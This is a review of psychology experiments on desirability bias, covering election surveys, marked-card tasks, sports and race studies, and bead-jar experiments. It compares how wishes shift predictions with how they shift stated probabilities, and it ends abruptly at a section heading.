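# Experimental evidence on desirability bias in probability estimates

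## What desirability bias is and how an experiment can show it

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is a change in how likely a person thinks an outcome is, caused by wanting or not wanting it. A football supporter who gives her side a 60% chance, but would have given it 50% if she hadn't cared who won, has a desirability bias of ten percentage points. Psychologists have tested for the bias since the early 1950s, mostly by giving people a reason to hope for one result of a card draw, a quiz or a match and then asking what they expect. People were accusing each other of wishful thinking long before these tests. They accuse investors, generals and party loyalists of it, and more recently people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, many of whom have money, a job or a reputation that depends on the answer. How seriously to take the accusation depends on how large the effect is, which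 is hard to measure properly.

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the experiments and gave the definition that most later researchers use. Desirability bias means that wanting an outcome causes a person to expect it more, and not wanting it causes them to expect it less. Observing this effect directly would require comparing what the same person expects when they want the outcome and when they don't, but nobody can observe both at once. Most of the confusion about wishful thinking comes from replacing that comparison with something easier to observe.

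The usual stand-in for desirability bias is overoptimism, which means expecting good outcomes more than the facts warrant, whatever the cause. Many of the causes have nothing to do with wishes. Krizan and Windschitl mention people who underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what makes a person vulnerable to it, and roulette players who fall for the gambler's fallacy. Some people use probability scales in a way that raises all their estimates, for welcome and unwelcome events alike. Desirability bias can also occur without overoptimism. A supporter who gives her team a 40% chance when its real chance is 50% is too pessimistic, but if she would have said 30% had she not cared who won, her wish has still raised her estimate.

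Desirability bias is a form of motivated reasoning, which covers any case in which wanting a conclusion helps a person reach it. For example, students who did badly on a test rate it as less valid, and people find a research claim less convincing when it implies bad news for them. The evidence for motivated reasoning in general is good, but it does not automatically apply to forecasts, for reasons given at the end of this section.

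Some optimism is justified because people can influence the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so her desire raises her chances, and she is right to take it into account. Tests of desirability bias therefore use outcomes that participants cannot affect. Experimenters must still watch for imagined control, since people are more hopeful about a coin toss when they toss the coin themselves.

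### The evidence from elections

Desirability bias is also different from a correlation between what people prefer and what they expect. That correlation is the evidence most people have in mind when they say wishful thinking is common.

The correlation between preference and prediction is well established. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would, according to figures Hayes published in 1936. Granberg and Brent later examined the national surveys for the presidential elections from 1952 to 1980 and found correlations of .42 to .68 between voting intention and predicted winner, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. About 80% of each major candidate's supporters expected their candidate to win. The pattern held in 2020. In *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential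 election*, Smith, Windschitl and Crawley (2026) asked some voters to take the perspective of someone with the opposite preference before predicting the winner, but this did not change the link between preference and prediction.

Since only one candidate can win, many of these people were wrong. That establishes error, and leaves open what produced it.

One possible reason that preferences and expectations are correlated is that the same information affects both. A voter who learns that a politician is thoughtful, for example, may like him better and also rate his chances higher. Krizan and Windschitl (2009) point out in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that a researcher would have to control for what each voter knows as well as how much, because two equally well-informed voters may have learned different things, one that the politician is thoughtful and the other that he is impetuous.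 Researchers rarely attempt this in correlational studies.

Geography can also make voters' predictions match their preferences without any bias. Suppose two states are the same size, 70% of voters in one support Carter, 70% in the other support Reagan, and every voter correctly predicts the winner in his or her own state. Then 70% of Carter's supporters live in the Carter state and predict a Carter win, and 70% of Reagan's supporters live in the Reagan state and predict a Reagan win. A survey that pools the two states will show a strong link between preference and prediction, although every prediction is correct.

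Uhlaner and Grofman (1986), in *The Race May Be Close But My Horse Is Going to Win*, raised this objection to the earlier analyses and tested it on the 1980 election. In states where Reagan and Carter finished within ten points of each other, 20% of Carter's supporters thought Reagan would carry their state, compared with 45% in states Reagan won by more than ten points. Voters were clearly responding to what they saw around them, but their surroundings explained much less of what they expected nationally. The share of Carter's supporters who expected Reagan to win the presidency was 11% in the close states and about 17% in the Reagan states, which was not a statistically significant difference. Uhlaner and Grofman suspected that voters generalise from a circle of acquaintances that is narrower than their state and mostly shares their opinion.

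Rothschild and Wolfers (2011), in *Forecasting Elections*, found that asking people who will win an election identifies the winner more often than asking them how they will vote. If people's expectations only reflected their own preferences, the first question could not have predicted winners better than the second.

Generalising from oneself can be statistically correct, an argument that Delavande and Manski (2011), in *Candidate Preferences and Expectations of Election Outcomes*, credit to the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Suppose a voter knows nothing about the electorate and regards every level of support for candidate A, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. She prefers A and treats herself as one voter drawn at random. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives her a 75% chance that A has a majority. A supporter of B who reasons the same way arrives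 at 25%, so their estimates differ by 50 percentage points without any desirability bias.

Real voters, however, know a good deal about the electorate. Their own vote is almost no evidence next to a published poll of a thousand people, so the fifty points should shrink to nearly nothing. Delavande and Manski expected this, but they found a large gap. In a national internet panel in September 2008, people who saw no chance that they would vote for Obama gave him on average a 40% chance of winning, while people certain to vote for him gave him 65%. Across that election and the state races of 2010, the estimates of committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 points. These results are better evidence than the older surveys because respondents stated probabilities and could all read the same polls. Delavande and Manski still declined to say what caused the gap. People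 may see or believe different polls for reasons other than which candidate they want to win.

Causation can also run from expectation to preference, as Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) showed by experiment in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. In the week before the 2000 election, they gave 288 people in California a questionnaire that opened with a forecast from supposed experts. Depending on the version, the forecast ranged from a 51–43 Gore victory through a tie to a 51–43 Bush victory. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be. Both Republicans and Democrats rated a candidate as more desirable when his win appeared more likely, although the effect for Democrats rating Bush fell just short of statistical significance. A second experiment, with 203 Stanford students, found the same effect for a large change in tuition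 fees. Students minded a steep rise less when they read that it was 80% likely than when they read that it was 20% likely. Small changes had no such effect.

In the better-known bandwagon effect, expectations also change preferences, but they do so because people join the side that looks popular. That effect should be strongest among people with no firm allegiance, yet in the election study the non-partisans' preferences did not change. The difference between the parties was by far the largest in the ratings, and the forecasts did not come close to erasing it. Reverse causation is therefore real and probably accounts for some of the election correlations, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for most of them.

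The best attempt to establish, without an experiment, which way the influence runs between preferences and expectations followed the same people over time. Krizan, Miller and Johar, in *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* (2010), questioned uncommitted young voters at four points in the month before the vote. Preferences shaped later expectations, but not the reverse. The result held when the researchers controlled for how popular the voters thought each candidate was, and it was stronger among those who identified more with a party. This makes pure reverse causation unlikely in that sample. But the same information could still have shaped both preferences and expectations, since a voter who reads something flattering about a candidate in week one may like him at once and only later conclude that he will win.

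### What a clean test needs

An experimenter can avoid these problems by controlling which outcome people want. The classic design is the marked-card task. Participants learn what share of a deck is marked, say 50%, and that drawing a marked card will win them money or, for another deck, lose them money. Then they say whether they expect to draw one. The two decks have the same share of marked cards and differ only in payoff.

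Randomly assigning the payoff addresses the rival explanations together. Knowledge, friends and temperament are on average the same across the groups given different payoffs, and participants' expectations cannot have produced the desire, because the experimenter created it. The test also needs an outcome that participants cannot control, a direct measure of what they expect, and a payoff that carries no information about the outcome. Telling people that they will earn money if the stronger team wins would spoil the test, because it would give them a reason to expect that team to win.

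The desire to win a dollar on a card is much weaker than the desires that come with lifelong party loyalty or a career, and Krizan and Windschitl themselves call the method somewhat contrived. A positive result in such a task shows that desire can move expectations, but a null result is weaker evidence about people who care a great deal.

Experimenters have measured the expectation in three ways. In a prediction, participants say which outcome will happen, such as that the card will be marked or that the red team will win. In a likelihood judgment, they say how likely the outcome is, in words, on a confidence scale, or as a probability from 0 to 100%. The third measure is a bet, from which the researcher infers how likely the bettor thought the outcome was.

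Bets are the hardest of the three to interpret, although they look the most serious because money is at stake. Suppose a marked card will cost a participant a dollar. If she also bets a dollar on a marked card, she wins the bet when she has to pay the penalty and loses it when she doesn't. Some people would welcome this as insurance, and their bets would make them look pessimistic. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that others may avoid betting against themselves because they find it dull, confusing or unlucky, and so will look like wishful thinkers. The chance to earn money from an accurate bet may also suppress a real bias.

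Loyalty also affects how people bet. In *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2018), Morewedge, Tang and Larrick offered college sports fans a free, real $5 bet against their own team. In two of their studies, more than 45% of the fans turned it down. Optimism cannot explain this unless those fans thought their team could not lose, because a free bet is worth taking if there is any chance of winning it. The researchers concluded that the fans refused because they did not want to be disloyal.

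### Odds ratios and Hedges' g

The effect of desirability on yes-or-no predictions, unlike its effect on probability estimates, is usually summarized with an odds ratio. In a card experiment that Irwin published in 1953, undergraduates expected a marked card 61% of the time when it would win them points and 48% of the time when it would lose them points. The odds of a "yes" were therefore 61/39, or about 1.56, and 48/52, or about 0.92. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean that the payoff made no difference. Because 61% is only 1.27 times 48%, the odds ratio should not be read as "1.7 times as often". It also depends on where on the scale a shift happens. A shift from 85% to 98% is also 13 points, but it would give an odds ratio above 8.

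The summary measure for stated probabilities is Hedges' g, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Suppose twenty people who will receive $10 if a team wins put its chances at 56% on average, while twenty who will receive $10 if it loses say 52%. If the standard deviation within each group is 20 points, g is 4/20, or 0.2. (Hedges' version also shrinks the figure very slightly for small groups.) If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the same four-point gap would give a g of 0.8, so readers can't tell from g alone how many percentage points a wish shifts the estimates.

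By a common convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Krizan and Windschitl give the matching odds ratios as roughly 1.4, 2.5 and 4.3, so Irwin's odds ratio of 1.7 is between small and medium.

### Why forecasts might resist wishes

Krizan and Windschitl had reason to doubt that forecasts would show the bias as strongly as other motivated judgments do. The psychologist Ziva Kunda had argued in 1990 that people reach the conclusions they want only as far as they can find a reasonable justification. Krizan and Windschitl added another constraint, which they call verifiability. Someone who predicts that a team will win on Saturday will know by that night whether they were right, whereas someone who decides that a test was unfair or that an unwelcome argument is weak will probably never be proved wrong. People who expect such a check have a motive to be accurate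 and to avoid setting themselves up for disappointment. In their 2009 paper, Krizan and Windschitl also mention the superstition that voicing a hope tempts fate, and the tendency to think more critically about an event as it gets closer.

Some of these motives can reverse the bias. A person bracing for bad news may state a lower probability for an outcome because she wants it so much. An average effect near zero could therefore mean that desire doesn't affect estimates, or that it raises some people's estimates and lowers others'.

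The argument is plausible, but it applies least to forecasts whose outcome is thirty years away or that nobody will score. It also implies that wishes should shift predictions less than probabilities, because "the red team will win" is proven false if the red team loses, whereas a stated probability of 70% is not. In the experiments, however, wishes shifted predictions more reliably than they shifted stated probabilities.

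## Predicting an outcome versus judging its likelihood in card draws and ball games

Marks published the first marked-card experiment in 1951. As Krizan and Windschitl describe it, each child in the study drew from five pairs of card packs. Picture cards made up 10% of both packs in one pair, 30% in the next, and so on up to 90%. A picture card won the child a point in one pack of each pair and lost the child a point in the other. Before each draw, Marks asked whether the child expected a picture card, and stressed that the question was about what they really believed would happen. With 10% picture cards, almost half the children expected one when it would win them a point, but none did when it would lose them a point.

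A child who judged by the proportions would have said no both times. Two years later, Irwin's undergraduates showed a much weaker bias, with an odds ratio of 1.7, compared with 15.9 for the children. No later study with adults found an effect nearly as large as Marks's. Wente, Goddu and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion about children in *Desires influence 4- to 6-year-old children's probabilistic judgments*.

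In 1954 the psychologist Julian Rotter objected to this whole line of work. He argued that wanting a card might make people more willing to say they expect it without making them actually expect it, because nothing in the task gives them a reason to keep their expectations apart from their wishes. A child who answers "yes, a picture" may only be voicing a hope.

Later experimenters tried to give participants such a reason. Crandall, Solomon and Kellaway (1955) told participants to answer accurately, and the bias persisted, but only for decks in which half the cards were marked. It also persisted when Irwin and Metzger (1966) and Budescu and Bruderman (1995) paid participants small amounts for accuracy. Budescu and Bruderman also found the bias at other proportions, but it was smaller than at 50%. They had the experimenter draw the card for some participants, in case people believed they were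 luckier when drawing it themselves. In two of their three experiments, it made no difference who drew.

These payments are a weaker answer to Rotter than they seem. On an evenly split deck, a participant has the same chance of being paid whichever card she names, so she loses nothing by naming the one she hopes for. The bias is largest on these decks. Uneven decks are a better test. If four cards in ten would win her a dollar and a correct prediction earns 25 cents, predicting a winning card lowers her expected accuracy payment from 15 cents to 10. People who do this are giving up money to side with their wishes, but only five cents on average.

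In 2005, Price and Marquez changed the question participants were asked. When participants predicted whether the card would be marked, they slightly favoured the outcome that earned them points, with an odds ratio of 1.3. When participants in the same task instead estimated the probability or rated their confidence on a five-point scale, the differences in three tests were close to zero or slightly pessimistic. However, Price and Marquez did not pay participants for accuracy.

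In 1965, however, Pruitt and Hoge had participants forecast random flashes of light that could win them money, and found the bias in stated probabilities as well as in predictions. The effect on probabilities was smaller, and it was not significant among participants offered cash for accuracy. In a 1998 experiment, Biner and colleagues made some participants hungry before a draw in which one card out of ten won a hamburger. The hungry participants were more confident of drawing the winning card.

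Krizan and Windschitl offered several reasons why wishes might shift predictions but not likelihood judgments. One is that in a card task the experimenter has already told participants the probability. Someone who knows that five cards in ten are marked can copy "50%" from the instructions, but can't copy a prediction in the same way. Always predicting the more common card is the best strategy, but most people instead predict each card about as often as it occurs, a habit known as probability matching, which leaves them free to choose on any single draw. A request for a number may also feel like a mathematics test, in which the participant could be caught giving a wrong answer.

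If these explanations are correct, a null result for likelihood judgments in the marked-card task is weak evidence that people's wishes don't affect their beliefs, because the task leaves little room for wishes to influence those judgments.

Price and Marquez proposed their own explanation, based on signal detection theory, the study of how people decide whether a faint signal is present. In their account, a person's desire for an outcome changes the threshold for predicting it but not the person's estimate of its likelihood. Someone who wants a marked card may predict one when she puts the chance at 40%, while someone who dreads it may not predict one until she puts the chance at 60%.

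### Guessing in the direction one wants

In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) proposed a biased-guessing account, in which people assess the odds realistically but tend to pick the outcome they would like when a prediction feels arbitrary. People have to guess when five of a deck's ten cards are marked. They can still guess when only four are marked, because a marked card will turn up four times in ten and nobody can tell in advance when.

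Windschitl and colleagues first ruled out the experimenter's influence as an explanation. In the older studies the experimenter usually knew which card would pay and asked for the prediction aloud, so a hopeful tone of voice might have influenced the answer. Windschitl and colleagues instead used a computer to announce the payoffs and record the answers out of the experimenter's sight. Fifteen students went through 30 decks of ten cards. Every card in a deck bore one of two marks, such as a Y or a Z, and one of these, the critical mark, was worth a gain of $1, a loss of $1 or nothing. Each correct prediction earned 25 cents.

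The students predicted the critical mark 68.7% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50.0% when it was worth nothing and 38.0% when it would cost them a dollar. Twelve of the fifteen leaned toward the outcome they wanted, and the other three showed no lean. With four critical cards in the deck, the students predicted the critical mark 3% of the time when it was worth nothing and 47% when it would win them money. They were therefore willing to forgo five cents of expected payment to predict it.

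A later experiment in the series compared predictions with likelihood judgments. All 46 students answered the same question about which card the experimenter had just drawn. Half clicked one of two buttons, and the other half moved a marker along a line from "definitely" one mark to "definitely" the other, with "equal chances" in the middle. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between decks where the critical mark would win a dollar and decks where it would lose one.

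| Critical cards out of 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, first experiment | 13.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| Predictions, later experiment | 25.0 | 38.6 | 40.9 | 45.5 | 22.7 |
| Likelihood judgments, later experiment | 4.4 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The gap peaked clearly at five cards in the first experiment, but in the later one it was slightly larger at six. Across all decks, the payoff shifted predictions by an average of about 35 points and likelihood judgments by five.

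Part of that difference comes from the measures themselves. A prediction is all or nothing, so a very small change in belief can flip it from one card to the other. Windschitl and colleagues therefore also counted how often the marker was on the critical card's side of the line's midpoint. By this count the gap was still only eight points, significantly smaller than the gap in predictions. This fits poorly with the idea that a wish makes "four in ten" look like more than it is, because a distorted view of the evidence should affect both kinds of answer.

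The five-point rise may still be real. The likelihood judgments came from only 24 people, the effect just missed statistical significance (p = .08), and the judgments rose in all five columns. The accuracy payment also didn't reward precision, since participants earned the 25 cents if their marker was on the correct side of the line, however far along it was.

In the most direct test of the account, 44 students rated each deck on two scales, one for their statistical assessment and one for their hunch, with no payment for accuracy. The assessments did not vary with the payoff. For decks with five critical cards, they averaged 50% under every payoff, with a standard deviation of less than one point, so practically everyone copied the number from the deck, as Krizan and Windschitl had suggested people would. The hunches for the same decks averaged about 57% when the critical card would win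 a dollar and 50% when it was worth nothing.

The best feature of this experiment is that its instructions did not tell anyone to have hopeful hunches. But when participants could lose a dollar, the hunches were at 49%, hardly different from when they had no stake, whereas possible losses as well as gains had affected predictions. The hunches also shifted much less than the predictions had. Guessing explains a good part of the card results, but these differences suggest that it may not explain all of them.

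### Chance events and facts not yet known

Because most things people forecast are not pure chance, as card draws are, Windschitl and colleagues replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Participants won or lost a dollar if one particular answer, the critical one, was correct, regardless of which answer they picked. The 39 students in this condition picked the critical answer 57.9% of the time when they had reason to hope it was correct and 52.3% of the time when they had reason to hope it was wrong. This difference was not significant. The gap was 26 percentage points in a parallel group of 15 who worked with cards.

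The biased-guessing account can explain why payoffs affected trivia answers less than card predictions. A person who half-remembers something about whales would contradict herself if she answered "lion" because it paid better. A moved threshold should have affected both tasks about equally. To make guessing necessary again, Windschitl and colleagues gave 30 more students a set that included twelve very hard questions, such as whether Paris established its first police force in 1667 or 1676. The payoff shifted answers by 17.5 points on these questions, which was significant, and by nine points on the ordinary ones, which was not. The difference between the two effects was not significant either, so the evidence that wishes matter only when people have nothing to go on is weaker than the two results suggest separately.

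In both trivia experiments, the students later stated a probability for each answer on a form that did not remind them of the payoffs. Their wishes had no detectable effect on these probabilities, even for the extremely hard questions. This null result is more informative than those from card decks because the students had no given number to copy. It is still limited, since they may have forgotten the payoffs by then.

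Most real forecasts involve both aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge that someone could in principle find out. A football result depends on unpredictable bounces of the ball and on which team is better, which a spectator may not know. For *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), Windschitl, Miller and colleagues built races that involved both kinds. Students predicted the winners of races between toy cars on a sloping board, with a reason to prefer one of the two teams. Some pairs of cars looked equally fast, while in others one car was visibly newer or sturdier. Some races ran on smooth tracks, and others over posts, rough strips and lumps of caulk that slowed or diverted the cars unpredictably.

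The biased-guessing account implied that wishes should influence predictions more on the obstacle course, where a slow car sometimes wins by luck and a hopeful prediction is easier to excuse. The first study did not find this. The researchers then wondered whether participants were thinking only of what the obstacles might do to their own car, so they added more obstacles and described chance in favourable and unfavourable terms. Finally, they built a different, virtual task. Over six studies, the amount of chance had no reliable overall effect on the influence of wishes, although one of the two tasks gave some evidence of an effect.

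The studies found a desirability bias in predictions, and it was larger when the competitors looked evenly matched. That supports half of the biased-guessing account, but a shift in the threshold for predicting a win would produce the same pattern. If a wish lowers someone's threshold from 50% to 40%, it will change her prediction only in close races, where she puts the chance of a win between those two figures. The studies also show that the bias in predictions isn't limited to games of pure chance, although the trivia experiments had seemed to suggest it was.

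Vaguer odds also seem to make predictions more hopeful. Lench and colleagues found in 2014 that participants in a card game predicted more hopefully when they learned that their chance was between 10% and 50% than when they learned it was between 20% and 40%, although both ranges are centered on 30%.

### A basketball game and an obstacle race

The evidence that wishes shift predictions more than likelihood judgments still had two gaps. The direct comparisons all came from card draws or similar tasks, where participants knew the odds. They were also not quite fair, because a prediction allowed only two answers while a likelihood scale allowed many, including a safe one in the middle. In 2010, Windschitl and colleagues had concluded that the scale itself removed the bias. *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* (Park, Windschitl and colleagues, 2023)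 addressed both gaps by using real sporting events and asking for likelihood judgments that also allowed only two answers.

Their basketball study had 269 undergraduates at the University of Iowa. An experimenter flipped a coin to assign each student to the red or the white team and promised a candy bar if that team won. The student then watched about six minutes of footage from a women's college game played in 2010. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the red team led by one point and the white team had the ball. Some students predicted which team would win, and others said which team was more likely to win. Basketball games don't end in draws, so anyone who thought the red team more likely to win should have predicted a red win, and the two questions should have produced the same answers.

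Assigning students to a team by coin flip, with a candy bar at stake, shifted their predictions by about 50 percentage points but barely changed their likelihood judgments. Among students who made predictions, 76.3% of those assigned to the red team expected the red team to win, compared with 25.9% of those assigned to the white team. Among students who judged likelihood, the figures were 70.5% and 68.9%.

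Park and colleagues' prediction question had asked for "your prediction", while their likelihood question was impersonal and asked for a "best assessment". To check whether this difference mattered, they gave 53 more people an impersonal prediction question that asked for a best assessment. Of these, 77.3% still predicted a win for their own team, so the wording was not responsible for the earlier result.

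The race study was larger, with 314 undergraduates in the analysis, and Park and colleagues registered its hypotheses in advance. Participants followed a Spartan Race, a long-distance run over obstacles, in which Hobie Call kept a narrow lead over Cody Moat. They believed that they had picked their runner blindly from two boxes, but the assignment was random. If their runner won, they would rate pictures of sports winners or animal memes. If he lost, they would have to write about a time when they had lost a competition or an opportunity. They viewed still images of the race up to the last obstacle, and then each gave a prediction, a two-option likelihood judgment, or a likelihood judgment on a six-step scale from Hobie being "much more likely" to win to Cody being "much more likely".

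The table combines the two studies and gives the percentage of participants who favoured the side that was ahead when the footage or images stopped. Six-step answers are split at the midpoint.

| Event and question | Assigned to the side ahead | Assigned to the side behind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, prediction | 76.3% | 25.9% | 50.4 points |
| Basketball, two-option likelihood | 70.5% | 68.9% | 1.6 points |
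| Race, prediction | 82.6% | 17.7% | 64.9 points |
| Race, two-option likelihood | 84.7% | 55.8% | 28.9 points |
| Race, graded likelihood | 84.2% | 60.0% | 24.2 points |

Predictions were again significantly more biased than likelihood judgments, but in the race the likelihood judgments were biased too. The 29-point shift in the two-option judgments corresponds to an odds ratio of about 4.4, which is large by the usual convention, though much smaller than the odds ratio of about 22 for predictions.

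Park and colleagues also asked participants in both studies for numerical likelihoods after the main question. The assigned side had no significant effect on these numbers in the basketball game but did have one in the race (p < .001). These experiments therefore don't support the claim that desires have no effect on stated probabilities. However, because the numbers came after the main question, some participants who had just picked Cody may have chosen a number to match.

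It is unclear why likelihood judgments were biased in the race study but not in the basketball study. Park and colleagues point out that the race participants generally knew from the start that they would have to make a prediction, whereas the basketball participants did not. People who expect to make a prediction may focus on their own runner's chances as they watch, and so interpret the evidence more favorably. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also differed in the prize, the penalty, the medium and how sides were assigned. If it is right, rephrasing the final question would have a limited effect, because part of the bias would form before participants reached that question.

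In both events, the difference between the two kinds of question came from supporters of the side that was behind. People assigned to Hobie favoured him whichever question they answered, since the evidence also favoured him. Of those assigned to Cody, 82.3% predicted that he would win, but only 44.2% called him the more likely winner on the two-option question. Park and colleagues first noticed this pattern by accident in the basketball data, then registered it as a prediction for the race, which makes it much more convincing than a pattern found after the fact.

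Their last study tested whether the word "more" in the likelihood questions, as in "more likely to win", had influenced the answers, since it might have reminded people that one runner's gain is the other's loss. All participants were assigned to Cody, and 354 remained after the researchers excluded more than a quarter for failing memory checks. Of those asked to predict the winner, 66.3% chose Cody. On each of the three likelihood questions, two of which left out "more", between 41% and 44% favoured Cody.

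### Why a prediction invites a hunch

The two-option likelihood judgments were no more biased than the graded ones in either the earlier race study or this last one. The original biased-guessing account can't explain this, because it attributed the weaker bias in likelihood judgments to the many points on the scale. Park and colleagues revised the account to attribute the difference to how people interpret each question. In the revised account, people take a question about likelihood as a request to assess the evidence. A request for a prediction also calls for an assessment, but it leaves more room for a hunch, which is influenced by people's hopes and their wish to be optimistic or loyal to their side.

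They tested the premise separately, on 101 people recruited online. Participants imagined a coworker asking either which team would win a close football game or which team was more likely to win it, and rated whether the coworker seemed to want an assessment or a hunch. On a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a hunch, the prediction question averaged 3.34 and the likelihood question 2.88. In a follow-up, people read about someone who said that the evidence favoured one team and then picked the other. They found this less illogical when the pick was a prediction than when it was a likelihood judgment.

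The experiment supports the premise, but a difference of half a point on a five-point scale is small compared with the differences it has to explain. The experiment also didn't show that the people who read a question as a request for a hunch are the same people who answer it optimistically. Better evidence for the hunch account comes from studies that explicitly asked for hunches, such as the 2010 study with two scales, where people's answers became more optimistic.

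Participants in the basketball and race studies saw all the evidence before they learned whether they would predict the outcome or judge its likelihood, so the two groups must have watched in the same way. The difference between them arose afterwards, most probably when they chose their answer, although they may also have reviewed their memories with the question in mind.

This is a milder version of Rotter's old suspicion. Many of the people who predicted a win for Cody presumably thought he was less likely to win, judging by how others in the same position answered the likelihood question. Some researchers would conclude that only a shift in likelihood judgments counts as wishful thinking. Park and colleagues disagree, because people's actions may follow their predictions more closely than their likelihood judgments. Stuart and colleagues had used the same basketball footage in 2017 and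 found that people often chose to prepare as if the team they preferred would win. When Park and colleagues included that measure in their own basketball study, the choices followed the predictions very closely.

People's predictions also differ from what they think is likely even when nobody has given them a reason to prefer one outcome. Sun and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Prediction That Conflicts With Judgment*, studied events with several possible outcomes. When even the most likely outcome has a low probability, such as 20%, people often predict a less likely one, although they know which is most likely. The result feels unpredictable to them, so they follow a gut feeling or choose at random. They do this less when advising someone else than when predicting for themselves. This fits the idea that people guess when they see little basis for a prediction. A gap between someone's prediction and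 their stated probability therefore does not by itself show that they want the predicted outcome.

The caution applies to a case from the oil industry. In *Forecasting Abilities of Individual Petroleum Explorers* (2020), Milkov reported a survey of 104 petroleum explorers about eleven exploration wells. Most of the explorers had advanced degrees and more than 16 years in the business, but their yes-or-no forecasts were on average only slightly better than random guessing. Park and colleagues point out that many of them predicted success for wells to which they themselves had given less than a 30% chance.

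Hope of finding oil may explain these predictions, but Milkov did not test this by varying what anyone stood to gain. He also found that people who had generated a prospect or evaluated the company's private data forecast worse on average than those who had only the public information in the survey. Probability matching could also lead explorers to predict oil against their own odds. An explorer who gives each of eleven wells a 30% chance should expect about three discoveries. If she then marks three wells as successes to match that number, she will have predicted oil three times against her own odds, even if her wishes had no influence on her answers.

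## Bead jars and World Cup matches as tests of stated probabilities

In the seven experiments of *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Bar-Hillel and Budescu asked for probabilities instead of predictions and found hardly any sign that wishes changed the answers. In a later study of World Cup matches, they and Moty Amar found a shift, but argued that desire had probably not caused it.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu counted only a change in judged probability as a desirability effect, and much of the evidence for wishful thinking doesn't meet this standard. Krizan and Windschitl note their warning that people's choices and predictions don't always match the probabilities they have in mind. On this view, the early card experiments showed a bias in what people predict, and other researchers overstated this finding by treating it as a bias in how likely people think outcomes are.

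### Grids, jars, stories and the stock market

In the first four experiments, participants looked at a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. Drawing that colour would win them money in some cases and lose them money in others. The most accurate participant received an award.

These participants had to judge the proportion by eye, whereas those in the marked-card task could copy the probability from the instructions. Someone judging by eye can make an honest error in either direction, and wanting a particular outcome could influence which way they err.

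None of the four experiments found that people gave significantly higher probabilities to the colour that would pay them. The first two grid experiments found no significant effect, with a Hedges' g of 0.13 in the first. In the third grid experiment and the bead-jar experiment, participants thought a colour less likely when it would win them money than when it would lose them money, with g at −0.45 and −0.63. Krizan and Windschitl call these reversed effects weak, although −0.63 is larger than a medium effect by the usual convention. They calculated all three values from test statistics because the original article did not give the means or standard deviations, so the size of the reversals in percentage points is unclear.

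The reversals could be chance, or participants could have been bracing for a loss. A 1966 experiment by Slovic makes the reversals a little harder to dismiss. According to Krizan and Windschitl, Slovic's participants judged the contents of five bags of chips and would earn money if the bags held a particular mix. Some overestimated the chance of the profitable mix and others underestimated it, and the underestimates were especially visible when he also offered money for accuracy. One speculative explanation is that people trying hard to be accurate overcorrect for a hope they notice in themselves, but the first two grid experiments offered a similar award without producing a clear reversal.

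The next two experiments used short stories about two contestants, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Some participants judged the probability that contestant A would win, while others judged how desirable that would be. Bar-Hillel and Budescu added details that made one contestant more appealing. In one version, participants imagined that they owned stock in one of the firms. These details did not raise participants' estimates of the probability that the favoured contestant would win.

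It is hard to add details that make one side more appealing without also making it seem more likely to win. A warm and patient parent, for example, appeals to readers but is also more likely to persuade a judge. In the 1993 draft of the article, Bar-Hillel and Budescu specified that the added details should have no bearing on who would win. Any detail that broke this rule would have produced a false sign of wishful thinking, so this problem can't explain why they found none. Krizan and Windschitl make the better objection that the outcomes were purely hypothetical. Someone who only imagines owning stock in a firm has little reason to care whether it wins.

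Bar-Hillel and Budescu then gave participants a real stake in the outcome by promising them a ticket for a $75 lottery if one particular contestant won. They did not pay participants for accuracy. Participants now gave a contestant a higher probability if their ticket depended on that contestant than if it depended on the rival. The effect was statistically significant but very small (g = 0.15). If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference would be three points.

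The last experiment used a real event. Participants estimated the probability that the Dow Jones index, a measure of US share prices, would change by 20 points or more in a given week. Some would receive a lottery ticket if it did, and others if it didn't. Bar-Hillel and Budescu also promised $20 to the participant whose estimates came closest to an expert's. The two groups gave similar probabilities.

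| Experiment | Stake | Accuracy payment | Effect of the stake on stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, first | Money won or lost on the draw | Award for the most accurate | Not significant (g = 0.13) |
| Grid, second | Money won or lost on the draw | Award for the most accurate | Not significant |
| Grid, third | Money won or lost on the draw | Award for the most accurate | Reversed (g = −0.45) |
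| Bead jar | Money won or lost on the draw | Award for the most accurate | Reversed (g = −0.63) |
| Stories, appealing details | Imagined only | None | Not significant |
| Stories, lottery ticket | Ticket for a $75 lottery | None | Small and significant (g = 0.15) |
| Dow Jones | Ticket for a $75 lottery | $20 for the most accurate | Not significant |

The stakes were small. If fifty people had held tickets for the $75 lottery, each ticket would have been worth $1.50. In their 2009 paper, Krizan and Windschitl doubt that the small stakes explain the null results, because equally small sums shift people's predictions. They concede that hopes outside the laboratory may work differently.

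### Whether the accuracy payment hid an effect

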